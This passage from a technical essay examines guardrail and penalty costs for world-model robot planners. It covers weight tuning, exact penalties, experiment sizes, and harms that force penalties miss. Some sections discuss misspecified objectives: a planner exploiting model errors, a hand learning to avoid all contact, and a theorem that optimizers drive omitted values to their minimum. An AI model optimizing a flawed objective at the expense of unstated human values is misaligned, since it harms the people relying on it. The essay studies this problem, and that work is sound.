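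σ√(2 ln N)

where N is the number of candidates. That is about 3.4σ for 300 candidates and 4.3σ for the 9,000 that their planner evaluates per plan. The formula assumes a fixed set of candidates, whereas CEM keeps adapting its samples, so it is only a guide.

Liu and colleagues measured how the gap between predicted and actual error grew as a planner searched for actions in a simulated maze. The planner improved its actions by following the gradient of the predicted cost. In the first 10 updates, the actual error at the end of the executed actions fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 updates it was 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling, and the gap had nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. For recorded actions, the same model underestimated the error by only 1.9 on average.

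Neither group tested a running cost, but the same errors can affect predicted contacts and object positions. These models may be especially likely to mispredict collisions, because researchers often train them on successful demonstrations, which presumably contain few accidents.

The problem is less severe where the model is accurate. On PushT, with the DINO-WM model, Jia and colleagues found that in 29 of 34 failures a known solution would have had a lower cost than anything the planner tried. A running cost should be more reliable there, provided the search finds a gentle plan. Where the model is poor, keeping the search close to recorded behaviour helps. Liu and colleagues trained a network to propose actions like those in the training data and used the world model to choose among 100 proposals. The actual error was 20.2, lower than after any number of gradient updates they tested. Limits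 on the actions also help here, since the planner can enforce them without predicting the contact.

### Planners that skip the intermediate states

Predicting a plan step by step takes time, and a terminal cost uses only the last step. The world model in Zhang and colleagues' Fast-JEPA therefore predicts the final encoding directly from the current encoding and the complete sequence of actions. Across four simulated tasks, direct scoring succeeded in 96.33% of episodes and took 10.78 milliseconds per plan, compared with 96.08% and 20.54 milliseconds for step-by-step scoring. The difference in success is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the main gain is speed.

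Both versions score only the final state, so the comparison doesn't test whether intermediate states are useful to a planner with a running cost. Such a planner needs them to penalize predicted contacts or object positions along the way. A designer who adopts direct scoring for speed can still penalize actions, but can't penalize the robot for knocking into an object halfway through the plan.

Fast-JEPA can recover these states because the same model can predict the outcome after any of the plan's five blocks of actions. Zhang and colleagues already use such predictions to build a first guess for the search. Scoring only each candidate's final state takes 2.32 milliseconds per plan, so predicting all five states would take about 11.6 milliseconds if the time grew in proportion. Planning would then take about 20 milliseconds in total. In the cube task the robot executes 25 actions, lasting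 1.25 seconds, before it plans again, so the extra time would hardly matter there. Checking intermediate states only for the best few candidates would save some of that time, but the search might already have discarded all the gentle ones.

### Guardrail costs

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed building safety into a planner in much this way. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system that chooses its actions by minimizing a cost summed over the states its world model predicts. One part of this cost, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, so training can't change it. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. In later talks, LeCun calls the approach "objective-driven AI" and adds guardrail objectives, which are fixed costs that apply whatever the task. He argues that such a system must respect its guardrails by construction,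 because it can act only by minimizing the objective.

The guarantee holds only for guardrails set as hard limits, and only for harms that the model predicts. (A learned safety filter, which checks actions separately from the task objective, also depends on what it has learned to recognize.)

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a more basic objection in his 2023 essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable system treat people well, and that LeCun's proposal leaves this problem unsolved. Byrnes is concerned with systems far more capable than a tabletop arm, but the arm already has a smaller version of the problem. Zhu and colleagues could write their guardrail in one line because two balls collide at a known distance. "Don't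 damage anything" has no such formula, so the designer has to break it down into quantities that the planner can predict, and any harm left off the list adds nothing to the cost. LeCun is a co-author of DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2 and LeWM, whose planning costs all measure distance to a goal image and include no guardrail term.

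## Setting the weight or limit and testing whether it helped

After breaking "don't damage anything" down into quantities the planner can predict, the designer has to give each one a weight or a limit. A weight that is too low doesn't change the plans, and one that is too high can keep the robot from doing its task. The designer can calculate a weight's effect with a formula for a simple reach, but has to measure it in a cluttered room.

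### The weight on a simple reach

Take again the reach through free space with a penalty on squared acceleration, now with a weight w on the goal and a weight λ on the penalty. Minimizing w(D − x)² + 12λx²/T³ gives the distance x that a plan of duration T covers towards a target at distance D:

x = Dw/(w + 12λ/T³)

With w = 1 and T = 2 seconds, a weight of λ = 0.1 gives a plan that covers 87% of the reach, and λ = 1 gives one that covers 40%. Only the ratio of λ to w matters. A designer can also choose the share p of the reach that a plan should cover and work backwards:

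λ = wT³(1 − p)/(12p)

For p = 0.9 this gives a weight of λ ≈ 0.074. If the horizon is shortened to 1 second with the same weight, each plan covers only 53% of the distance, so the weight needs retuning whenever the horizon changes.

These shortfalls are less serious than they look, because with replanning, a heavier acceleration penalty slows the arm in free space but doesn't stop it short of the target. With λ = 1, each plan leaves 60% of the distance uncovered, so after five complete plans about 8% remains. An arm that replans continuously, and so never finishes a plan, also converges on the target for any λ. Its error shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 1.8 seconds with λ = 1, and every 1.1 seconds with λ = 0.1.

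### When a penalty stops the robot

The arm keeps going because the penalty is squared, which makes a very small movement almost free. A cost that grows in proportion to distance behaves differently. Suppose the arm has to push through a heavy curtain and pays μ for every metre of pushing. The plan then costs

w(D − x)² + μx

and the arm stops when the remaining distance is μ/(2w). With w = 1 and μ = 0.1, that is 5 cm short of the target. Planning again from there gives the same answer, and a longer horizon doesn't help.

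A fixed penalty can stop the arm much earlier. Suppose the arm has 0.4 m to go and must first push past a stiff catch, which adds 0.1 to the cost. If the horizon covers only 0.1 m of travel, moving on reduces the squared distance from 0.16 to 0.09. That saves 0.07, less than the penalty, so the arm stays still. Each new plan starts from the same state and gives the same result, so the arm never moves. With a horizon that covers the full 0.4 m, moving on saves 0.16 and the arm pushes through. A robot that stops in front of a contact may therefore need a longer horizon rather than a lower weight.

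Wheeled robots can stop short of their targets even when they aren't touching anything. A robot that can't drive sideways has to shuffle back and forth to shift by a small distance y. The commands it needs are roughly proportional to √y, so a squared penalty on them is roughly proportional to y, while the benefit of moving is proportional to y². When y is small enough, the penalty exceeds the benefit and the robot stands still. *Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles* (2022) examines when quadratic costs make standing still the only optimal plan from some starting positions, however long the horizon. In a simulation in *Optimization Based Solutions for Control and State Estimation in Non-holonomic Mobile Robots* (2018), a controller with quadratic running costs brought such a robot close to its target but never all the way. A different running cost, with the same horizon of 37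 steps, got it to the target.

### Penalties that reproduce a limit

Whether a weighted penalty can enforce a limit depends on its shape. Suppose the arm gets closer to its goal by pressing harder, so that the goal cost is (10 − F)²/10 for a force of F newtons, and the designer wants to keep F at or below 5. The table shows the force at which the total cost is lowest:

| Penalty on the excess over 5 N | Weight | Chosen force |
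|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5 | 7.5 N |
| Linear | 1.5 | 5 N |
| Linear | 10 | 5 N |
| Squared | 0.1 | 7.5 N |
| Squared | 1 | 5.45 N |
| Squared | 10 | 5.05 N |

At the 5-newton limit, pressing harder lowers the goal cost at a rate of 1 per newton, which is called the limit's multiplier. If a linear penalty's weight exceeds the multiplier, any excess force adds more penalty than it takes off the goal cost, so the planner stops exactly at the limit. Such a penalty is called exact. A squared penalty is close to zero just above the limit, so the planner always goes slightly over if doing so lowers the goal cost. The force cost in TACTIC and the collision cost of Zhu and colleagues are both squared, so a designer who copies them should set the threshold so that the penalty starts somewhat before the force or distance that matters is reached.

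Exact penalties are hard to set because, as *A recursively feasible and convergent Sequential Convex Programming procedure* (2018) notes, designers are unlikely to know the multiplier in advance. It also varies from scene to scene. If the goal cost in the example becomes (20 − F)²/10, the multiplier rises to 3, and the linear weight of 1.5 that enforced the limit now lets the arm press with 12.5 newtons. Engineers therefore tend to use large weights. *A new formulation of Economic Model Predictive Control without terminal constraint* (2020) gives an informal argument for why this works. If some plan reaches the goal without breaking the limit, its cost doesn't depend on the penalty weight. The best plan can't cost more than that plan, so its total violation is at most a constant divided by the weight.

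Many controllers combine linear and squared penalties. *BP-MPC* (2023) applies both to the violation, and the combination is exact if the linear part has a large enough weight. The sharp corner in a linear penalty can cause problems for gradient-based planners, but not for CEM.

### Limits that the robot cannot keep

*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains that the controller produces no command when no plan satisfies a hard limit. The robot therefore needs a backup controller. If a heavy enough penalty replaces the hard limit, an arm that is already pressing too hard backs off as fast as it can.

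Limits on the commands themselves don't have this problem. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) points out that a controller can always enforce some hard limits, such as those on how fast a command changes. A sensible design therefore puts hard limits on commands and heavy penalties on their predicted results.

Neither a weight nor a limit helps if the robot reacts too slowly. A hand that advances at 5 cm/s against a surface with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m adds 50 newtons every tenth of a second. *Contact Harness* (2026) tested an agent built on a vision-language model, which used a robot to push a part into a hole. In one version, the agent had information about the force and how to adjust it, but no fast low-level force control. Eight runs of that version had sustained peaks of 76 to 103 newtons, above the 50-newton bound, and two others never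 reached the bottom of the hole. A force limit for a rigid contact should be enforced by a fast low-level controller, with the planner's penalty as an addition.

### Adjusting the weight automatically

Instead of guessing a weight, a designer can state how much disturbance is acceptable and let an algorithm find the weight. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this approach. They point out that nobody can work out beforehand which weight will produce a desired level of safety. If it is too low, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. In the Lagrangian methods they tested, the weight λ changes during training, roughly like this:

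λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the average cost per episode, d is the permitted cost, and η is the step size. If d = 25, η = 0.01 and C is currently 75, the weight goes up by 0.5. The weight keeps rising until C falls to d, and after that it can fall again.

The tests covered 18 simulated tasks in which a robot moves among things it should avoid. Compared with the same learning algorithm without a safety penalty (TRPO), the version with an adaptive weight cut the cost rate over training by about 74%, but it also cut the task reward by about 70%. With a four-legged robot, it earned almost no reward. The method removes the guesswork from setting the weight, but meeting a given limit can still mean losing most of the task reward.

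A designer of an MPC planner could use the same rule on a set of practice scenes, raising the weight when the robot disturbs more than the limit allows and lowering it when the robot disturbs less. The weight would then suit the average practice scene, but it might not suit the one with the wineglass.

### What a total can hide

Limits on a sum or an average allow occasional severe events. Suppose one plan presses on a glass with 2 newtons for 20 steps, and another hits it once with 30 newtons. Adding up the forces gives 40 for the gentle plan and 30 for the blow, so the planner selects the blow. Squaring the forces before adding them gives 80 and 900, and using only the peak force gives 2 and 30, so either change makes the planner select the gentle plan.

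*Habitat 2.0* (2021), a simulator for training household robots, shows how easily a limit or penalty on force can go wrong. In its picking task, the robot fails if the contact force added up over an episode exceeds 5,000 newtons. That allows 25 newtons at each of the 200 steps, but also a single blow of 4,900. The reward also includes a force penalty, which the published formula sets to the larger of 1 and 0.001 times the force. As written, any force up to 1,000 newtons has the same penalty as no contact. The researchers may have meant the smaller of the two, but then every blow above 1,000 newtons would have the same penalty. Plotting the penalty for a light touch, a hard push and a crash would quickly reveal either problem.

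Averaging over episodes also hides how the cost is spread among them. Under the limit of 25 that Ray and colleagues used, an agent passes if it touches something for 25 steps in every episode, or if it touches nothing in nine episodes and spends 250 steps in contact in the tenth. Ray and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their cost rate, which can be the same for a steady training run and an erratic one.

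### Harm beyond the horizon

A running cost covers only the states inside the plan. This is harmless if the robot can still avoid a side effect once it appears in the plan. If the arm pushes a glass at 5 cm/s towards a table edge 10 cm away, a plan with a 1-second horizon doesn't initially include the fall. The plan includes it once the glass is within 5 cm of the edge, when the arm still has time to stop.

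Suppose a robot arm tips over a bottle, and the water takes 5 seconds to reach a laptop. If the planning horizon is shorter than that, the bottle has already tipped by the time the robot predicts the wet laptop. The horizon has to stretch from the last moment when the robot could prevent the harm to the moment when the harm appears in the predicted states. In the cube task of Zhang and colleagues, a plan lasts 1.25 seconds, which is far too short to predict the damage to the laptop in time. The designer can penalize an earlier event, such as the bottle tipping, or use a terminal cost that estimates the harm after the horizon ends.

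### A robot hand that learned to avoid contact

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that penalizing force can teach a robot to touch nothing. They trained a five-fingered robot hand to press a block with more than 5 newtons, for a reward of 1. Their penalty applies to impact, which they define as the increase in force from one time step to the next:

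m = max(0, f_{t+1} − f_t)

A smooth threshold at 2 newtons makes small increases nearly free. With their settings, an increase of m newtons costs

m × (1 − 1/(1 + e^{2(m − 2)}))

For one finger pressing straight down, a jump from 0 to 5 newtons in a single step incurs a penalty of about 5, far more than the task reward. Building up the same force in ten steps of 0.5 newtons takes half a second and incurs a penalty of about 0.24, leaving a net reward of about 0.76. But when the researchers trained the hand in simulation with only the task reward and the impact penalty, it reliably learned to avoid all contact, because it encountered the penalties before it found the reward.

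A failure to act doesn't prove that the weight is too high. Here the objective favoured the right behaviour, but the learning process never discovered it. A planner with a good model doesn't have to learn from penalised attempts, but CEM can fail in a similar way if its samples include many hard contacts and no gentle one that completes the task.

Huang and colleagues solved the problem with a curiosity reward. They trained a network to predict the impact penalty and rewarded the hand for contacts whose penalty the network predicted badly, mainly when the penalty was low. The hand then learned to press gently, and it learned as quickly as it had without any penalty. A more common curiosity reward, based on the motion of the hand and its joints, led the hand to try interesting poses but not to touch much.

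In a second task, an impact above 3 newtons "broke" the block and ended the episode with a reward of −0.5, while success was worth 5. This time the hand trained on the task reward alone broke the block a few times and then learned to avoid contact. Adding the impact penalty, which had prevented learning in the first task, made learning easier here, probably because it distinguishes a soft touch from one that nearly breaks the block.

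Huang and colleagues repeated both tasks on a real hand with a foam block, using three training runs for each method, and the penalty-focused curiosity again worked best. This is reasonable evidence about learning, but the task was simple. The block's "fragility" was a rule in the software, and the researchers measured forces on the block rather than damage to it.

Later projects dealt with the problem in other ways. The picking task in *Habitat 2.0* also rewards the robot for each bit of progress toward the object, which encourages it to approach despite the force penalty. The trained policy picked up the right object in 86.3% of episodes in apartments it hadn't seen. Watanabe and colleagues raised their weight on foot velocity only after the robot dog could walk. Ni and colleagues had to address a similar training collapse in household robots.

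### What the benchmarks measure

Studies that vary a generic penalty and also record what happens to nearby objects seem to be rare. Safety Gym, the set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues introduced, has fragile "vases" in some scenes, but it uses an object-level penalty for touching or moving them, not a generic one. The published scores also combine vases with everything else the robot should avoid.

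Safety Gym could still support the missing experiment. *Goal*, in the documentation for a successor called Safety-Gymnasium, describes a task with eight hazard zones and one vase in the easier version and ten of each in the harder version. Ray and colleagues don't penalize the robot for hitting the vase in the easier version. A researcher could add a penalty on speed or contact force there and count how often the vase moves.

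Habitat 2.0 uses generic penalties that depend only on force, and its picking scenes are cluttered. One experiment varied the force limit used in training. Robots with cameras were efficient at every setting, and robots without them became more efficient as the limit got stricter. The blind robots succeeded surprisingly often (78%), apparently by moving slowly and feeling their way, though they exceeded the force limit twice as often as the sighted ones. These results cover success, speed and force, but not how far the clutter moved. For its complete household tasks, the benchmark drops the force limit and counts a task as done if each target object ends up within 15 cm of its goal.

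The closest match is a navigation study by Xia, Shen and colleagues (2019), *Interactive Gibson Benchmark (iGibson 0.5)*. Simulated robots had to cross furnished rooms with ten extra objects on the floor, such as baskets, shoes and toys. Each robot received a penalty of 0, 0.1 or 1 whenever it was in contact with an object, regardless of which object it was. The researchers scored how direct the robot's path was and how much effort it exerted on its surroundings, a measure that combines the mass it displaced and the force it applied.

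The light penalty worked well for the larger robot, Fetch. Fetch's path score was nearly the same as with no penalty and its effort score was better, so it seems to have avoided unnecessary contacts. The heavy penalty raised the effort score further, but Fetch took long detours and sometimes failed to get past a blocked spot. The smaller robot also avoided more kinds of objects as the penalty increased. With no penalty it steered around sofas, which it couldn't push. With the light penalty it also avoided baskets, and with the heavy one it avoided cups as well.

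These experiments support the idea that a contact penalty can reduce disturbance, but the score is a poor guide to damage. Its displacement part is

m₀l₀ / Σ m_i l_i

where m is mass, l is distance travelled, and the sum includes the robot itself (number 0). If a 6 kg robot drives 10 m and pushes a 0.3 kg mug for 1 m, it scores 60/60.3, or 0.995. The mug hardly counts, whether or not it breaks. A detour also improves the score. Pushing a 2 kg basket for 1 m gives 0.94 on a 5 m drive and 0.97 on a 10 m drive. And because the effort score doesn't require the robot to arrive, one that wanders about without touching anything gets full marks.

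*Bench-NPIN* (2025), a benchmark for robots that push things while moving, also reports efficiency and interaction effort separately. In manipulation, *Force Map* (2023) comes close to the missing experiment, though its system used no running cost. The system predicts from an image where the objects in a pile press on each other, then chooses a direction in which to lift one of them out. The other objects moved about 10% less when the robot used these predictions, which is a modest gain.

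### A test with three objectives

To find out whether a generic penalty protects the surroundings, a designer can run the same planner in the same scenes with three objectives:

1. The terminal cost alone.
2. The terminal cost and the generic penalty.
3. The terminal cost and an object-level cost, such as a charge for moving or toppling things.

Comparing the first two conditions shows how much disturbance the generic penalty prevents. The third shows how much more a planner could prevent if it had information about the objects, which helps distinguish a weak penalty from a scene where some disturbance is unavoidable. A fourth condition would use only the terminal cost but slow the arm to match its speed under the penalty, to show whether slowness explains the benefit. All conditions should share starting positions, object layouts, models and search settings, and the designer should tune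 the weights on other scenes.

The designer also has to compare the objectives at equal task success, because a robot that stops moving disturbs nothing. Suppose the generic penalty reduces the share of runs with a disturbance from 50% to 35%, but makes the robot stop early in 30% of runs. If half of those runs would otherwise have included a disturbance, stopping early accounts for the whole improvement. The designer can try several weights for each objective, plot the disturbance rate against the success rate, and compare the curves where success is the same. Comparing only the successful runs is riskier, since a cautious planner may succeed mainly in easy scenes.

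Force readings, such as those from the threshold tests by Jain and colleagues, don't show which objects moved. The designer should also record each object's final displacement, its greatest displacement along the way, and whether it toppled, fell, spilled or broke. These records should come from cameras or markers that the planner has no access to. If they came from the planner's own model, any object missing from that model would count as undisturbed.

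### How many runs it takes

Small tests can easily miss a useful effect. For two conditions with disturbance rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of runs in each is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (5% significance), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size (80% power).

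| Disturbance without the penalty | With the penalty | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | about 40 |
| 50% | 35% | about 170 |
| 50% | 45% | about 1,560 |

Three conditions with 170 runs each make 510 runs, which would take 17 hours on a real robot at two minutes per run, including the time to put everything back. Using a stricter significance level to account for the three pairwise comparisons raises the number to about 230 runs per condition.

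Many robot experiments are much smaller. The real-arm tests by Jain and colleagues and the manikin tests by Madan and colleagues had 20 attempts per method. If 10 of 20 runs without the penalty involve a disturbance, a standard exact test finds a significant difference only if no more than 3 of 20 runs with the penalty do. A drop to 7 of 20, the 35% in the example, would be too small to rule out chance.

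Testing both planners on identical scenes reduces the number of scenes needed, because the designer can compare outcomes scene by scene. Suppose that in 20% of scenes only the unpenalized planner disturbs something, in 5% only the penalized one does, and in the rest the two have the same outcome. The rates still differ by 15 percentage points, but about 85 scenes are now enough to detect the difference. Simulation can supply thousands of runs, so a designer can compare weights there first, then test the most promising ones on the real robot.

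## Damage that motion and force penalties cannot express

For some kinds of damage, no penalty weight works, even if the designer tunes it over thousands of simulated runs. A penalty steers the planner away from a harmful plan only if that plan has a higher value of the penalized quantity than a harmless one, and many harmful plans don't.

### When no weight can help

Suppose a robot has to clear space on a desk by putting one of two sheets of paper in the bin. One is scrap and the other is a letter that the owner needs. They have the same size and weight and lie equally far from the bin, so the arm moves at the same speeds, uses the same torques and meets the same contact forces with either sheet. The goal image shows only a clear patch of desk, which both plans achieve. The cost of a plan P is

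J(P) = g(P) + w·m(P)

where g is the goal cost, m is the total of any motion or force penalty, and w is its weight. Both plans have the same g and the same m, so they have the same J for every w. Squaring the forces or adding a threshold doesn't help, because the planner would compute the new penalty from the same readings and get the same result twice. A hard limit on those readings either allows both plans or forbids both.

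On a real robot, exact ties are rare. For a harmful plan H and a safe plan S, the difference in cost is

J(H) − J(S) = [g(H) − g(S)] + w[m(H) − m(S)]

and the planner prefers H when this is negative. If the letter lies closer to the bin than the scrap, m(H) is smaller than m(S), and every increase in w makes the planner more likely to throw the letter away. If the scrap lies closer, the penalty happens to protect the letter. Since the distance to the bin has nothing to do with what is on the paper, the penalty does no better than a coin toss over many desks.

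*HazardArena* (2026) contains test scenes built in pairs of this kind. In one pair, a robot picks up a power bank and puts it down, on a tray in the safe scene and on a cooktop in the unsafe one. The two scenes share their starting conditions and require the same motor skill. The pairs test whether a learned policy that can do the safe task will also carry out the unsafe one. The robot's hand ends up in a different place in each scene, but a penalty on speed, effort or force does not depend on what is underneath the hand.

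Coarser signals give the same reading to more events that differ in damage. Li, Eret and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPRO*, criticize earlier benchmarks for recording only whether a robot touched something, which doesn't distinguish a 2 mm nudge from a sweep that knocks a cup off the table. Recording the force and the distance pushed would distinguish those two events, but it still would not distinguish the letter from the scrap.

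### A glass that tips at half a newton

A toppled glass does leave a trace in the force readings, but a very small one. *Receding-Horizon Pushing with Composable Object-Centric Policies* (2026) gives the two forces that matter when a robot pushes an object horizontally and slowly:

F_tip = mgL/(H cos θ)

F_slide = μmg

Here m is the object's mass, g is gravitational acceleration and μ is the friction coefficient between the object and the table. L is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the edge that the object would tip over, H is the height of the push, and θ is the angle between the push and the direction straight out across that edge. The object slides or tips, whichever takes less force.

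Take a 0.2 kg glass with a base radius of 3 cm, pushed 12 cm above the table. For a round base θ is zero, so

F_tip = 0.2 × 9.8 × 0.03/0.12 ≈ 0.49 newtons

The mass cancels when we compare the two forces, and this glass tips before it slides if μ is above 0.03/0.12 = 0.25. On a rubber mat with μ = 0.6, sliding would take about 1.2 newtons, so the glass tips. On a slippery table with μ = 0.2, it slides at about 0.39 newtons. *Before the Tipping Point* (2026) points out that the tipping force depends on where and in which direction the robot pushes, while the sliding force can stay constant. If the robot pushed the same glass 3 cm above the mat, tipping would take about 2 newtons, so the glass would slide.

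Half a newton only starts the glass tipping. To go over, it has to turn until its centre of mass is directly above the rim of its base. With the centre of mass 6 cm up, the distance from there to the rim is √(0.03² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.067 m, so the centre of mass has to rise by about 7 mm. The energy required is

0.2 × 9.8 × 0.0071 ≈ 0.014 joules

If the glass then rolls off a table 0.75 m high, the fall releases 0.2 × 9.8 × 0.75 ≈ 1.5 joules, about a hundred times the 0.014 joules of work the arm did in pushing it. Gravity supplies that energy, and the arm isn't touching the glass when it hits the floor at nearly 4 m/s. The robot's own readings include only the work of the push and its force of half a newton, which is well below the 2- and 5-newton thresholds discussed earlier.

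Avoiding the glass takes more work than toppling it. Suppose the arm could clear the glass by lifting its 0.3 kg mug an extra 10 cm. That takes 0.3 × 9.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.29 joules, not counting the weight of the arm. Suppose also that the goal image shows the glass upright, and that a toppled glass raises the latent distance by 0.05 (an invented number). With no penalty on work, the planner lifts the mug. With a penalty of w per joule, lifting adds 0.28w more to the running cost than pushing through does, so the planner topples the glass once w exceeds about 0.18. A penalty meant to make the robot gentler can therefore cause damage that the terminal cost alone would have prevented.

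A force threshold of 0.3 newtons would protect this glass, but it would also stop the robot from opening most drawers. A push of half a newton doesn't move a full bottle, but the sensor gives the same reading for the bottle and the glass until the glass starts to tip.

Simulated robots in cluttered scenes also move objects far more often than they press hard on furniture. Li, Eret and colleagues tested three learned policies on 80 household tasks, with and without clutter near the robot's path. They counted an object collision when a non-target object moved more than 1 cm or turned more than about 6 degrees, and a furniture collision when the robot kept pressing on fixed furniture with more than 10 newtons. Adding 6 to 15 obstacles raised the share of episodes with an object collision from 3% to between 27% and 37%, depending on the policy, while furniture collisions stayed between 6% and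 12%. A force alarm on the furniture would therefore have missed most of the new disturbances. The published results don't include the forces on the displaced objects, so it is unclear how many disturbances a force limit on the whole arm would have caught.

### Harm with little or no change in the signals

A light touch can cause a serious accident. According to *Samsung Recalls Slide-In Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2024), a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), people and pets could accidentally turn on the front-mounted knobs of about 1.1 million electric cookers. Samsung had received over 300 reports of this since 2013, and the cookers had been involved in about 250 fires. CPSC's *LG Recalls Electric Ranges Due to Fire Hazard* (2025) covers about 500,000 more cookers with the same hazard. The notices don't give the force involved, but a robot's forearm could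 presumably do what a pet can. The robot's force sensor would register the contact, but the reading would be the same if the cooker were unplugged, so its size doesn't indicate whether the touch could start a fire. Force readings also don't show the effects of bumping a valve or a light switch.

With fragile objects, the same force can do very different amounts of physical damage. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, describe a simulator that keeps a "health" score for every object, starting at 100. At each time step, contact reduces the score by

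d = Λ max(αF_∥ + βF_⊥ − E, 0)

F_∥ adds up the parts of the contact forces that lie along the object's acceleration, which are large in a blow or a drop. F_⊥ adds up the remaining parts, which are large when something squeezes the object without moving it. α and β set how sensitive the object is to each. E is the load the object can take unharmed, and Λ sets how fast damage builds up beyond that. To use invented values, suppose a blow produces a load of 12. A wineglass with E = 10 and Λ = 20 loses 40 points, while a tin with E = 200 loses none. A generic force penalty has one threshold and one weight for both objects.

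The letter is a harder case than the wineglass, since binning it does no more physical damage than binning the scrap. Even the health score doesn't represent this kind of loss. It gives every object the same 100 points, so a crushed paper cup and a crushed laptop count equally. The price of such losses can't be derived from the arm's torques either. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites a remark by Littman and co-authors that it is hard to put a meaningful price on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

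A robot can contaminate food without colliding with anything. In an example from *HomeGuard* (2026), a robot puts a sandwich down next to raw chicken. Putting it down at the other end of the counter could take the same motion. A gripper that handles the chicken and then the salad can also spread contamination, while moving just as a clean gripper would. *IS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for household robots, covers similar hazards of placement and order, such as storing food with medicine or pouring water near electrical devices. The instructions for compiling its safety guidelines exclude risks that affect only the robot, including collisions, so motion penalties would miss many of the hazards that remain.

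Other harm begins long after the plan ends. A power bank on a cold cooktop is harmless until someone turns on the burner, perhaps the next day. With a longer horizon and a model that predicted the fire, a cost on the power bank's temperature would penalize leaving it there, but a generic penalty on motion or force still wouldn't, because the fire doesn't push on the arm.

Whether an action is harmful can also depend on what the owner asked for. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) contrast a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but only breaking the vase is a side effect. A force penalty for cracking an egg is the same whether or not the owner asked for an omelette. Harm can also depend on what the robot has already done. If it hands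 someone their daily tablet twice, the second delivery is dangerous even if it repeats every joint angle and force of the first, which was safe.

### When the penalty favours the worse plan

Harm by omission lowers the measured motion and force, so the penalties favor it. Suppose a robot has filled a pan and the tap is still running. Turning off the tap takes effort and contact. If the goal image shows a dry tap, turning it off might lower the goal cost by 2 and add 4 to the effort total. At an effort weight of 0.4, the added penalty is 1.6 and the robot turns off the tap, but at a weight of 0.6, the penalty is 2.4 and the robot leaves the water running.

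The same calculation applies to putting things back. To return a cup it has nudged out of place, an arm must reach for it, touch it again and move it, and all three actions incur generic penalties. The planner restores the cup only if doing so lowers the goal cost by more than the weighted penalties it adds. Raising the penalty weight might prevent some nudges, but the robot will also correct fewer of them, close fewer doors behind it and pick up less of what it drops.

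A running cost would not suit the tap anyway, because the tap has to run while the pan fills. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes IS-Bench as having some safety conditions that must hold before every action and others that only have to hold once the robot has finished. "The tap is off" is a condition of the second kind, and a terminal cost can represent it if the final state includes the tap.

A route that permanently removes options can also incur a lower penalty. Krakovna and colleagues use a small grid world in which a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the simulated robot pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box sideways, and the box remains movable. The robot has to push the box either way, so a penalty on contact doesn't favour the better route, and any penalty per step or per metre favours the route that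 traps the box. At a fixed speed, a penalty on squared speed also favours that route, because it adds up over more steps on the longer one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a more general theory of what happens when an objective leaves something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, they model a world with several attributes that a person values and a limit on how high all of them can be together. A machine optimizes an objective that includes only some of these attributes. They prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because as long as one is above its minimum, the machine can lower it further in exchange for a gain in the objective.

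In their example, the value to the person is the sum of four attributes, whose squares can total at most 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 5, for a sum of 20, and none can fall below zero. If the objective contains only two of the attributes, optimizing it raises those two to about 7.1 each and drives the other two to zero. The objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while the real value drops from 20 to 14.1.

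This matches the example with the mug, where lifting it clear of the glass takes work that the penalty discourages. But the theorem assumes that every attribute competes for the same limited resource, which isn't always true on a table. If the glass stands well away from the direct route, the gentlest plan leaves it alone, and increasing the penalty's weight does it no harm. The theorem is therefore a reason to look for conflicts between the penalty and the surroundings, but it does not imply that every penalty will cause damage. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an objective that includes every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which optimizing it can still be catastrophic.

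### What adding up step costs cannot state

The letter and the sandwich show the limits of the chosen signals. If the planner could predict that the letter would end up in the bin, a fixed penalty for that event would express the harm. Adding up costs step by step has other limits, even if the planner correctly predicts what happens to every object.

Abel and colleagues studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Running costs usually have the same form with the sign reversed. The researchers defined a task as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, or a ranking of paths, and proved that under each definition there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. In another, an agent has two states and two actions, and must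 use a different action in each state.

A household version of the second example shows why. A robot passes two windows, A and B, and has to leave exactly one of them open, so that the room gets air without a draught. Let a_open and a_shut be the costs of the two choices at window A, and b_open and b_shut the costs at window B. Then

(a_open + b_shut) + (a_shut + b_open) = (a_open + b_open) + (a_shut + b_shut)

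The left side is the total cost of the two acceptable plans, and the right side is the total cost of the two unacceptable ones. If both unacceptable plans cost more than either acceptable plan, the right side would be larger. But the two sides contain the same four numbers, so they are equal, and no choice of step costs can rank the plans correctly. If the state at window B includes whether A is open, the cost at B can depend on it, and a correct ranking becomes possible.

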